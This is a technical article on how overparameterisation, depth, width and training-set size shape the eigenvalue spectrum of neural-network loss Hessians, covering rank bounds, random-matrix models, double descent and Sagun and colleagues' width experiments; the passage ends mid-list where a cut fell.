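# Overparameterisation and the shape of the loss Hessian spectrum: the effects of depth, width and training-set size

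## The loss Hessian, its spectrum, and three meanings of overparameterised

The loss Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the network's parameters. Its eigenvalues, which together form its spectrum, measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions around a given setting of those parameters. In many trained networks, nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are much larger. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, attributed the concentration near zero to overparameterisation, which means roughly that a network has more parameters than its training data can determine. Testing that explanation requires a careful definition, because "overparameterised" has at least three meanings, and a network can be overparameterised in one sense but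 not another.

### From loss to spectrum

A neural network is a function with p adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Given an input, such as the pixels of an image, it computes K outputs. A network that sorts images into ten classes has K = 10, with one score per class. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, averaged over N training examples. Squared loss adds up the squared differences between outputs and target values. Softmax cross-entropy uses the softmax function to turn the K scores into probabilities that sum to one, then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in small steps against the gradient, the list of the loss's p first derivatives.

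The Hessian is the next derivative up, a table of p rows and p columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. Two parameters are enough to see how it works. Let the output be a times b times the input, and let there be one training example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is then

L = ½(ab − 1)²

and the Hessian has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). At a = b = 1 the network fits its example exactly and all four entries equal 1. Move a short distance t in the direction where a and b grow together, and the loss rises by about t². Move in the direction where a grows and b shrinks by the same amount, and the loss barely changes. These two directions are the eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretch factors are the eigenvalues, here 2 and 0, and near a minimum a step of length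 t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λt². The zero has a plain cause: every pair with ab = 1 fits the example, so the perfect solutions form a curve, and the flat direction runs along it.

A network with millions of parameters has a Hessian with millions of eigenvalues, so the focus shifts to their overall pattern. The many small eigenvalues form the bulk, and the few that are much larger are the outliers. In a November 2026 review in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng report that trained deep networks consistently have a broad bulk near zero and a small number of outliers. Some networks instead, or also, show a power law, in which the k-th largest eigenvalue falls roughly as k^(−s).

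Some of these patterns change abruptly, so they are described using the physics term "phase transition", which means a sudden change in a system's behaviour as some control quantity crosses a critical value, as when water freezes. Strictly, the change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Huang and Deng class the interpolation threshold, the model size at which a trained network first fits every training example, as a transition point, marked by a blow-up in the fitted model's variance across data samples. Another candidate is the outlier transition, where an eigenvalue separates from the bulk as the ratio of data to parameters changes.

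### The Hessian as a sum of two matrices

The loss on one example depends on the parameters θ only through the K outputs z₁, …, z_K. By the chain rule, its slope along parameter i is

∂ℓ/∂θᵢ = Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂z_c)(∂z_c/∂θᵢ).

Each term is a product, so differentiating again with respect to θⱼ gives two pieces by the product rule:

∂²ℓ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = Σ_c Σ_d (∂z_c/∂θᵢ)(∂²ℓ/∂z_c∂z_d)(∂z_d/∂θⱼ) + Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂z_c)(∂²z_c/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ).

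Averaging the double sum over the training examples gives the Gauss-Newton term G, and averaging the single sum gives the residual term R. The Hessian is exactly G + R. Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig (2021), in *ViViT*, use the same letters, while Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, call G the "outer-product Hessian" and R the "functional Hessian". The factor ∂ℓ/∂z_c in R is an error, equal to output minus target for squared loss and predicted probability minus the 0-or-1 label for cross-entropy.

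In the two-parameter example, G has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and R is (ab − 1) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). At the perfect fit, R is zero. At a = b = ½, the error ab − 1 is −¾. G then has eigenvalues ½ and 0, R has eigenvalues −¾ and ¾ along the same two directions, and their sum, the Hessian, has eigenvalues −¼ and ¾. All of the curvature in the direction where G has eigenvalue 0 comes from R. The negative eigenvalue also comes from R, because G cannot have negative eigenvalues when the loss is a convex function of the outputs, as both losses here are.

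### Why more parameters force zeros in G

Let Jₙ be the table of first derivatives of the K outputs on example n, with K rows and p columns, and let Aₙ be the K-by-K matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then

G = (1/N) Σₙ Jₙᵀ Aₙ Jₙ.

The rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of its terms' ranks. Each Aₙ has rank at most K, so G has rank at most NK. Dangel and colleagues state this bound, as does Granziol (2020) in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*. If p exceeds NK, at least p − NK eigenvalues of G are exactly zero, regardless of the data or the training.

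Softmax cross-entropy lowers the bound slightly. Adding the same constant to all K scores leaves the probabilities, and hence the loss, unchanged, so one of the K output directions is always flat. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (Korbit and Zanon, 2026) gives the output matrix as Aₙ = diag(q) − qqᵀ, where q is the vector of K predicted probabilities. Multiplying Aₙ by a vector of ones gives q − q = 0, so Aₙ has rank at most K − 1. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) bounds the rank of G by N times the rank of this output matrix, which is N(K − 1) here. Singh and colleagues likewise replaced K by K − 1 throughout their rank formulas for cross-entropy, and the formulas then matched the measured ranks on three image datasets.

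The guaranteed zeros belong to G, but the Hessian also contains R. Sagun and colleagues argued that R drops out late in training, provided the errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, measured both terms in VGG11, an image-recognition network with 28 million parameters, and found that R was never negligible beside G, while G was sometimes negligible beside R. So R can turn exact zeros of G into small nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian. If a network trained with squared loss fits every target exactly, R is zero, and the zero eigenvalues have the same geometric meaning as in the two-parameter case. According to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), for a smooth network and almost any dataset, the parameter settings that fit exactly either do not exist or form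 a surface of dimension p − NK. A network trained with cross-entropy cannot fit its labels exactly, because finite scores cannot produce a probability of exactly one.

The bound is also often far above the actual rank of G. For a deep linear network (several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them), Singh and colleagues proved that with full-rank weights the rank of G is b(r + K − b), where r is the rank of the input data's covariance and b is the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. A linear network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has p = 79,400, and the formula gives a rank of at most 7,840 however many examples there are. With 60,000 examples, NK is 600,000, which is more than p, so the general bound doesn't guarantee any zero eigenvalues, yet G has more than 71,000 of them. In networks with nonlinearities, Singh and colleagues found many tiny eigenvalues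 instead of exact zeros, but the linear formula still predicted the edge of the near-zero bulk well. The spectrum can therefore have a large bulk near zero even when p ≤ NK.

### Three meanings of overparameterised

Sagun and colleagues acknowledged that they used "overparameterised" vaguely and that it has several possible definitions. Three are in common use, and only the last depends on the outcome of training.

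- **p > N.** More parameters than training examples. This is the natural count for a network with a single output.
- **p > NK.** More parameters than fitting constraints, since each example supplies K target numbers. Dangel and colleagues define the word this way, and it is the condition that forces zeros in G under squared loss.
- **Able to fit in practice.** The training procedure actually reaches a perfect fit on the training set.

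The counts are easy to work out for a network with one hidden layer of w units on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights and a bias (an added constant), and each of the 10 outputs has w incoming weights and a bias. That makes 785w + 10(w + 1), or p = 795w + 10, the formula that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, use for this architecture. The smallest width that meets each condition is:

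| Condition | 1,000 examples | 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| p > N | w = 2 | w = 76 |
| p > N(K − 1), zeros forced in G under cross-entropy | w = 12 | w = 680 |
| p > NK, zeros forced in G under squared loss | w = 13 | w = 755 |

A network of width 10 has 7,960 parameters, so with 1,000 examples it is overparameterised by the criterion p > N but not by p > NK. The same is true of a network of width 100, which has 79,510 parameters, on the full 60,000 images. Under cross-entropy with 1,000 examples, at least 70,510 of the wider network's Gauss-Newton eigenvalues, about 89 per cent, must be zero. With 60,000 examples, the counting argument does not require any to be zero.

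Belkin and colleagues trained networks of this kind on 4,000 MNIST images and observed the interpolation threshold at NK, which is 40,000 parameters or a width of about 50. They expected the same rule to hold for other datasets, so ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might need around a billion parameters. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this idea more broadly in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* They trained a network on a small sample and, each time it reached 100 per cent training accuracy, retrained it from scratch on a larger one, until it failed. The largest sample it fitted perfectly is its effective model complexity. To rule out runs that had stopped too early, they checked that the gradient was small, that the loss had settled and that the Hessian had no negative eigenvalues.

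Standard training typically fitted far fewer examples than the network had parameters, so p > N does not guarantee a fit. However, convolutional networks, which reuse the same small filters across an image, could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters. MNIST was the easiest of the image sets to fit and ImageNet the hardest, and random labels were harder to fit than true ones. These results do not contradict the counting argument, which is about matching 10 target values per image, and that means solving 10 equations per image. Classifying an image correctly only requires the correct class's score to exceed the other nine, and if the labels follow a simple enough rule, one setting of the parameters can satisfy that for any number of images. A classifier can therefore reach perfect training accuracy with p well below NK.

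### Measuring a spectrum without writing down the matrix

The Hessian of the width-100 network has about 6.3 billion entries, and that of VGG11 about 784 trillion. Researchers avoid storing it by computing only its product with a chosen vector v. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, so two gradient computations suffice:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

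Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this method on language models with up to 100 billion parameters. Automatic differentiation, the software technique that computes gradients, can also compute the product without a finite step ε.

The Lanczos method uses such products to estimate the spectrum. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, subtracts any overlap with the vectors already collected, rescales the remainder and repeats. After m rounds it has m mutually perpendicular vectors. The Hessian restricted to them is an m-by-m matrix with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it, so its eigenvalues are quick to compute. Each eigenvalue has a weight, the squared first entry of its eigenvector, which estimates the share of the full spectrum near that value. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation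 into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, ran 90 rounds, replaced each eigenvalue with a narrow Gaussian of the corresponding weight and averaged over ten random starts. They checked the result on an MNIST network with 15,910 parameters, the count for width 20, which was small enough for them to compute the exact spectrum. The area between the estimated and exact smoothed curves was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve.

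That accuracy applies to the smoothed curve, not to individual eigenvalues near zero. Lanczos finds large, well-separated eigenvalues first. In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), ten rounds recovered all nine outliers of a network whose largest eigenvalue was about 62,000 times the scale of its bulk. The eigenvalues near zero have no such gaps, and a few dozen computed values must represent thousands or millions of true ones. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes each computed value as the representative of a group, and *Accurate Density of States Estimation* (2026) notes that an estimate with fewer peaks than the true density cannot resolve all its features. Smoothing removes further detail. Ghorbani and colleagues use Gaussians with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so an eigenvalue of 0.0005 and an exact zero look the same on their plots.

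Rounding also adds error, which Granziol and Juarev put at around 0.00001 for a typical Hessian-vector product in 32-bit arithmetic and around 0.01 in the 16-bit format common in training large models. It also stops the Lanczos vectors from staying perpendicular, which produces "ghost" eigenvalues, spurious copies of true ones. Papyan accepted the ghosts so that he could store three vectors instead of all of them, and found that the estimates on synthetic test matrices were still good. Some researchers don't try to classify eigenvalues near zero. For example, the method in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) excludes eigenvalues within a set band around zero from its counts of flat and negative directions. Finding the exact number of zeros requires building the matrix. Singh and colleagues did so in 64-bit arithmetic, and shrank their images to 64 inputs to make this feasible.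 Lanczos evidence is therefore strong on outliers and the rough shape of the bulk, but weak on whether a bulk eigenvalue is zero or merely tiny.

The spectrum also depends on which examples the loss is averaged over. The Hessian at the trained parameters can be computed on the training set or on held-out test data. Papyan did both for VGG11, which had 28 million parameters, using 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Both spectra had a cluster of eigenvalues at zero, as expected with far more parameters than images, and both had outliers, but they differed clearly in magnitude. For the test Hessian, N in the rank bound is the number of test images. The errors in R also change, because a network that has fitted its training set still makes mistakes on unseen images.

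## Linear regression: how the spectrum changes as parameters overtake data

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of p input features. It has one output, so K = 1 and the conditions p > N and p > NK are the same. With random inputs, the ratio of p to N fixes the whole spectrum of its Hessian, which makes it the simplest place to watch parameters overtake data. Stack the N training inputs as the rows of a matrix X with p columns, and let w be the weights and y the targets. The loss and its Hessian are

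L(w) = (1/2N) ‖Xw − y‖²

H = XᵀX / N.

The output is linear in the weights, so its second derivatives are zero and the residual term R is zero everywhere. H depends only on the inputs, not on the weights w or the labels y, so its spectrum does not change during training. If the features have mean zero, H is their sample covariance matrix, estimated from N examples.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Suppose the entries of X are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance matrix is then the identity, and with unlimited data every eigenvalue of H would equal 1. With limited data the estimates scatter around the truth, and the Marchenko-Pastur law describes the scatter when p and N are both large. Write γ = p/N. The nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from λ₋ = (1 − √γ)² to λ₊ = (1 + √γ)² with density

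ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ),

and if γ > 1 a further share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero.

When p = 1,000 and N = 4,000, √γ is ½ and the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25. If N falls to 1,000, the lower edge reaches 0 and the upper edge is 4. About 64 of the 1,000 eigenvalues are then below 0.01, and the smallest is usually under one millionth, though none is exactly zero. If N falls to 250, √γ is 2, so 750 eigenvalues are zero and the other 250 lie between 1 and 9, which restores the gap above zero. The eigenvalues still add up to about 1,000, the total variance of the features, so the 250 nonzero ones average about 4.

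The exact zeros are therefore the only feature of a trained network's spectrum that overparameterisation produces in this model. The nonzero eigenvalues form one continuous band, with no outliers and no power law.

### Small eigenvalues and the peak in test error

Now let the targets follow a true linear rule plus random noise of variance σ². Pick an eigenvector u of H with eigenvalue λ > 0. The noise tilts the loss along u by a random slope of variance σ²λ/N. The minimum moves by that slope divided by the curvature λ, so the fitted weight along u is off by a random amount of variance σ²/(Nλ). A fresh input has variance 1 along u, so this direction adds σ²/(Nλ) to the expected test error. Over all the sampled directions, the noise adds

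(σ²/N) Σ 1/λᵢ.

With N = 1,000, a direction with λ = 1 contributes 0.001σ², and a direction with λ = 0.0001 contributes 10σ². Under the Marchenko-Pastur law the average of 1/λ over the nonzero eigenvalues is 1/(1 − γ) when p < N and 1/(γ − 1) when p > N. There are p such eigenvalues in the first case and N in the second, so the noise contributes a variance of

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for p < N, and σ²/(γ − 1) for p > N.

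Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, reached the same formulas by a method from statistical physics, which compares the fitted model with one that has one data point, one feature and one parameter fewer. For p = 1,000 they give:

| N | Exact zeros | Nonzero eigenvalues | Variance due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | none | 0.25 to 2.25 | 0.33σ² |
| 2,000 | none | 0.09 to 2.91 | σ² |
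| 1,100 | none | 0.002 to 3.82 | 10σ² |
| 1,000 | none | 0 to 4 | diverges |
| 900 | 10% | 0.003 to 4.22 | 9σ² |
| 500 | 50% | 0.17 to 5.83 | σ² |
| 250 | 75% | 1 to 9 | 0.33σ² |

For p > N the weights that fit the data exactly are not unique. Gradient descent started near zero picks the smallest such w, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and this solution puts no weight on the p − N directions that the inputs never sampled. It therefore misses part of the true rule. If S is the variance of the noiseless targets, the total test error is

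σ²/(1 − γ) for p < N, and S(1 − 1/γ) + σ²γ/(γ − 1) for p > N.

Part of the S term is bias, the error that remains after averaging over all training sets. The rest, S(γ − 1)/γ², is extra variance, which arises because different training sets sample different directions. The training error is σ²(1 − γ) up to p = N and zero beyond it, so p = N is the interpolation threshold.

In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the number of parameters grows. Belkin and colleagues made it widely known in machine learning, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades further, at least to Opper's work. Linear regression has the peak and the second fall, but the second fall can be modest. With S = 10σ², the ratio in Rocks and Mehta's plots, the formula gives a test error that falls to about 6.3σ² at γ ≈ 1.46, then climbs towards 11σ²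 as γ grows. At γ = 0.25 it is only 1.3σ². The formula also implies that extra data can increase the test error. With p fixed at 1,000, the error grows without limit as the number of examples rises from 684 to 1,000.

Rocks and Mehta attributed the peak to poor sampling. They computed the ratio of the training inputs' spread to that of new inputs along the eigenvector with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The ratio was 0.7 in an example with more data than parameters, about 0.006 at p = N, and 1.9 with more parameters than data. At the threshold, the training points barely differ in that direction, so the slope fitted through them mostly reflects noise, and new inputs vary enough for the error in the slope to affect predictions. Past the threshold, each training input has a sizeable component that the others lack, so every direction the training data covers is sampled reasonably well.

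The peak in test error appears only if the small eigenvalues have noise to amplify. If the targets follow a linear rule without noise, test error does not diverge. If the true rule is nonlinear, the part that a linear model cannot express acts as noise, and Rocks and Mehta found overfitting at p = N even with noise-free labels. A penalty on the size of the weights removes the divergence by adding a constant to every eigenvalue in the denominator.

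They also solved a model closer to a neural network, with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where only the output weights are trained. Here p is the number of hidden units, so it can vary while the data stay the same. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue again goes to zero at p = N, whatever the number of input features, and the test error diverges there. Past this threshold both bias and variance fall, and with fewer input features than examples the test error traces the full double-descent curve. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, describe the same behaviour through effective dimensionality, which counts the parameter directions that the data determine.

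### A random-matrix model of a trained hidden layer

Once the hidden layer trains too, R is no longer zero, and its size depends on how badly the network fits. Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, treated both parts of the Hessian as random matrices at critical points, where the gradient is zero. They modelled G as a sample covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. In the simplest version of the calculation, R is a symmetric matrix with independent random entries, so its eigenvalues follow Wigner's semicircle law, a half-ellipse centred on zero. Its variance is 2ε, where ε is the loss. The Hessian's spectrum then depends only on ε and γ.

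The calculation needs strong assumptions. The errors, the inputs and the weights are all independent normal variables with mean zero. G and R are also "freely independent", which for large matrices means roughly that the eigenvectors of one point in random directions relative to those of the other. Under free independence there is a rule for adding spectra. Let m(z) be the average of 1/(z − λ) over the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Then

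z = 1/(1 − γm) + 2εm + 1/m,

where the first term comes from G and the second from R. This is a cubic equation for m, and the imaginary part of its solution gives the density of eigenvalues. Setting the lower edge of the spectrum to zero gives the loss above which negative eigenvalues appear:

ε_c = [1 − 20γ − 8γ² + (1 + 8γ)^(3/2)] / 16.

This critical loss is 0.125 when data vastly outnumber parameters, 0.043 at γ = ¼ and zero at γ = 1. In the example with p = 1,000 and N = 4,000, the spectrum runs from 0.25 to 2.25 at zero loss, and its lower edge falls to zero as the loss rises to 0.043. With N = 250, any positive loss spreads the 750 eigenvalues that are exactly zero into a narrow hump, which runs from about −0.08 to 0.08 at a loss of 0.001. Pennington and Bahri predicted that the number of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the loss when there are few of them, and their simulations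 matched this.

Later theory contradicts free independence in at least one setting. *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2019) proves that the product of G and R tends to zero as the hidden layers of a fully connected network grow without limit and N stays fixed. Each matrix then acts only where the other is zero, so the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are those of G together with those of R. Under free independence, R would blur the eigenvalues of G. The paper's formulas matched the average of 250 trials of a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units on 256 shrunken MNIST images. The result applies when p/N tends to infinity, so it does not establish how G and R combine near p = N.

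The model, which combines a semicircle with a Marchenko-Pastur band, has no eigenvalues outside the bulk, but the measured spectra of trained networks consistently have outliers. *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (2021) also describes both laws as resulting from strong simplifying assumptions, such as the independence of inputs and weights.

### Other losses and other inputs

Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, dropped several of these assumptions and kept the model simple enough to solve. The prediction still depends on a single weighted sum w·x, but the loss can be any smooth function of it and the inputs can have any mean and covariance. The Hessian becomes

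H = (1/N) Σₙ aₙ xₙxₙᵀ,

where aₙ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w·xₙ. Squared loss gives aₙ = 1 for every example, and if the features are also uncorrelated with equal variance, the Marchenko-Pastur law holds exactly. In general it does not, and Liao and Mahoney worked out the limiting spectrum from the distribution of aₙ and the covariance of the inputs.

In logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, aₙ never exceeds ¼ and varies little, so the spectrum looks like a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur band. This resemblance is lost with exponential loss, where neither aₙ nor the eigenvalues have an upper limit and the eigenvalues form a long tail. It is also lost in phase retrieval, where the target is the square of a weighted sum, because aₙ can be negative and so is a sizeable fraction of the eigenvalues. The spectrum also depends on the inputs. With 800 parameters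 and 6,000 examples, it had a single bulk when half the features had variance 1 and half had variance 2, but two bulks when the variances were 1 and 4. Unequal feature variances may therefore also cause the multiple bulks seen in neural networks, which other researchers had attributed to the classes in the data.

The model also produces outliers. Let the inputs have a nonzero mean whose squared length is r, and take logistic regression with all weights at zero. The bulk is then a Marchenko-Pastur band multiplied by ¼, and one eigenvalue separates from it once r exceeds √(p/N), at

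¼ [1 + r + (p/N)(1 + r)/r].

Liao and Mahoney checked this with 512 parameters and 2,048 examples. The bulk ends at 0.5625, and an outlier separates from it once r exceeds the critical value of 0.5. At r = 0.8, the outlier is at about 0.59. The model has four examples per parameter, so outliers do not require overparameterisation.

A second kind of outlier comes from the weight vector w. With 800 parameters, 8,000 examples and a mean of zero, one eigenvalue separated from the lower edge of the bulk as w grew longer, then merged back into it. Its eigenvector still aligned more and more closely with w, so an eigenvector can be informative even when its eigenvalue is close to the bulk.

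These results assume Gaussian inputs, a single layer, and weights chosen independently of the training data. Training violates the last condition by making the weights depend on the data. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this dependence for gradient descent on a neural network. It finds that diagonal blocks of the Hessian keep a generalised Marchenko-Pastur bulk throughout training, and that training changes their spectra only by adding outliers.

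### Following real networks across the threshold

Theorists can describe double descent exactly in linear regression, random-feature models and kernel methods, but Huang and Deng report that there is still no complete theory for nonlinear deep networks, so the evidence there comes from measurement. In 2020 Rocks and Mehta noted that no comprehensive study had examined how a deep network's spectrum changes through the interpolation threshold.

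Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, filled part of that gap. They first generalised the regression argument. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate how far the fitted parameters move when one example joins the training set. Applied to a new example, they give a test loss of roughly the training loss plus

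(1/(N + 1)) Tr(H⁻¹C),

where C is the average, over new examples, of the loss gradient times its own transpose. If C is σ² times the identity, this is essentially the sum (σ²/N) Σ 1/λᵢ from linear regression. For a single output, they showed that the test loss is at least a quantity inversely proportional to the Hessian's smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

To prove that this bound diverges when p is a fixed multiple of N, they assumed squared loss and R = 0 at the trained weights. They also assumed that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the gradient covariance changes by at most a constant factor during training, and that the initial output gradients are independent random vectors without heavy tails. Their example that meets all these assumptions is a network that trains only its output weights, the model Rocks and Mehta had solved. For networks that train all their weights, the argument is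 closer to a heuristic than a proof, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

For those experiments, Singh and colleagues needed the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, so they computed full Hessians, which limited them to small networks. They trained fully connected networks with two and three layers, across many widths, for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training set) on MNIST1D, a small but harder variant of the digits task. Under squared loss, the test loss peaked near p = NK, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue dropped towards zero there, as it does in linear regression. Their explanation is that the number of parameters limits the Hessian's rank below this point and the number of constraints limits it above. Redundant features or examples shift the threshold, so the rank locates it better than counting parameters and constraints does.

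Cross-entropy behaved differently. The test loss peaked near p = N, where the whole spectrum, including the largest eigenvalue, had collapsed towards zero after 40,000 epochs. When the network assigns a probability close to one to every correct label, the output matrix diag(q) − qqᵀ approaches zero, and therefore so does G.

In larger networks trained with the same loss, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) found that curvature was highest around the interpolation threshold, where Singh and colleagues had found it vanishing. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, they trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20 per cent of the labels randomised. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, peaked near the threshold and then fell. The largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues also followed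 the double-descent curve.

The two studies differ in architecture, label noise and length of training, and neither isolates the cause. Noisy labels are a plausible cause, since a network that can only just fit them may assign intermediate probabilities, which keep diag(q) − qqᵀ large. Very long training on clean labels shrinks this matrix by driving the probability of the correct class towards one. Gamba and colleagues' measurements of the trace and largest eigenvalue are more reliable than those of the spectrum near zero, which iterative methods resolve poorly. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) also reports curvature that peaks at the threshold, but it measures curvature with respect to the input image, not the parameters.

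## Widening a small network on fixed data

A direct way to test whether extra parameters shape the spectrum is to train the same kind of network at several widths on a fixed training set and compare the Hessians. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) did this with 1,000 MNIST images in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, and in 2017 Sagun and colleagues looked more closely at the large eigenvalues. Their networks were small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly, so the results avoid the uncertainty of Lanczos estimates near zero.

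### Four widths, the same 1,000 images

In the 2017 experiment, Sagun and colleagues trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same images, with the same step size and number of steps. They plotted the 120 largest eigenvalues of each Hessian in order. The curve kept its shape as the network widened, and the number of outliers did not change. The extra parameters added eigenvalues near zero. The 2016 histograms, which cover the whole spectrum, also show that most eigenvalues are close to zero after training, and that more are close to zero when the hidden layer is wider.

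The MNIST networks had one hidden layer. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun mention two hidden layers at one point, but their parameter formula fits only one, and *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) also describes the 2017 network as having one. With N = 1,000 training examples and K = 10 classes, there are NK = 10,000 fitting constraints, and under cross-entropy G can have at most N(K − 1) = 9,000 nonzero eigenvalues.

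| Width | Parameters p | Overparameterised by count (p > NK)? | Zeros forced in G | Share of all eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,960 | no | none | 0% |
| 30 | 23,860 | yes | 14,860 | 62% |
| 50 | 39,760 | yes | 30,760 | 77% |
| 70 | 55,660 | yes | 46,660 | 84% |

The large eigenvalues of the narrowest network follow the same curve as the others, so outliers do not require p > NK.

Each extra hidden unit adds 795 parameters, and so 795 eigenvalues, but G can still have at most 9,000 nonzero eigenvalues. Going from width 30 to width 70 therefore adds 31,800 eigenvalues and raises the minimum number of zero eigenvalues of G by the same amount. This accounts for the growth near zero. It does not explain why the largest eigenvalues stay the same, because the top 120 could change without exceeding the limit of 9,000.

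The four widths also skip the crossing at width 12 or 13. One network is below that point and three are well above it, so the experiment cannot detect a peak or collapse in curvature that might occur near the crossing.

### Changing the data instead

Sagun and colleagues had a reason to expect the outliers to depend on the data. If the examples in each of the K classes are nearly alike, their gradients are too, and G is close to a sum of about K distinct terms. G should then have about K large eigenvalues, however many examples there are.

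To test this, they generated 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of points from Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions, with one class per cluster. The network had two hidden layers of 30 units and one output per class, for a total of 4,022 to 5,510 parameters. They reported that the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap equalled the number of classes.

Their appendix shows a looser match between the numbers of outliers and clusters. In 15 runs with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise, the researchers first chose the cutoff by looking for the bend in the plot. The count was exact in six runs, off by one in seven, and further off in two, one of which had 15 outliers for 10 clusters. An automatic rule that cuts at the largest gap was within one in 11 runs but found only two to four outliers in the other four, which had 10 or 20 clusters. In the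 listed runs with tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, the same rule found two or three outliers whether there were 2, 5, 10 or 20 clusters. The number of outliers therefore depends partly on how the cutoff is chosen.

The cluster experiment also changes two things at once, since each new class adds an output to the network. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) separates them with a regression problem in which the network has a single output, but the number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of input features. The number of outliers thus reflects the structure of the learning problem, which in classification often means the number of classes.

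To make the data harder without adding classes, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun drew points from two Gaussian blobs in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They trained networks with two hidden layers and between 18 and 434 parameters. Two Hessian eigenvalues lay outside the bulk at every size, and larger networks only added eigenvalues near zero. Switching from cross-entropy to squared loss did not change this pattern.

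They then kept the network fixed and increased the blobs' standard deviation until the classes overlapped. The two outliers grew well beyond the variation they had measured across more than 5,000 random starting points. The weight norms stayed similar, so larger weights alone could not explain the growth. Overlapping classes probably act like noisy labels, keeping the predicted probabilities intermediate and G large.

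A further test used random patterns in place of the MNIST images and kept the same architecture. The eigenvalue histogram looked very different from the MNIST one, both before and after training. This shows that the inputs affect the spectrum, but it does not isolate their effect on the outliers, because the whole histogram changed.

### The conjecture and the rank bound

From the two sets of results, Sagun and colleagues conjecture that, with the data fixed, "increasing the number of parameters merely scales the bulk of the spectrum". They also conjecture that, with the dimension fixed, changing the data, for instance by adding clusters or making them less separable, "only affects the outliers".

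The rank bound supports the first part for the three wider networks, where every added parameter adds a zero eigenvalue to G. However, the researchers also found small negative eigenvalues in the bulk of the full Hessian, which can come only from R. These made up the same percentage of the spectrum at each width, so their number grows sevenfold from width 10 to width 70, as p does.

They derived at least p − N zeros, which would be 6,960 at width 10 and is more than the table gives. They treated the classifier as having one output, the probability f of the correct class, with loss −log f. This splits the Hessian differently from G + R, into a first part with rank at most N and a second part, which they ignored.

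The second part is larger for a classifier that fits its data well. With two classes and f a logistic function of a score z, the curvature of the loss along z is f(1 − f). The first part contributes (1 − f)² and the second (1 − f)(2f − 1). At f = 0.99 these are 0.0001 and 0.0098, so the second part, which was ignored, holds about 99 per cent of the curvature. The safer limit is N(K − 1), which does not guarantee any zero eigenvalues at width 10.

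That network's many near-zero eigenvalues need another source. Some flat directions exist regardless of how many examples there are:

- A weight from a pixel that is blank in every training image has no effect on the loss.
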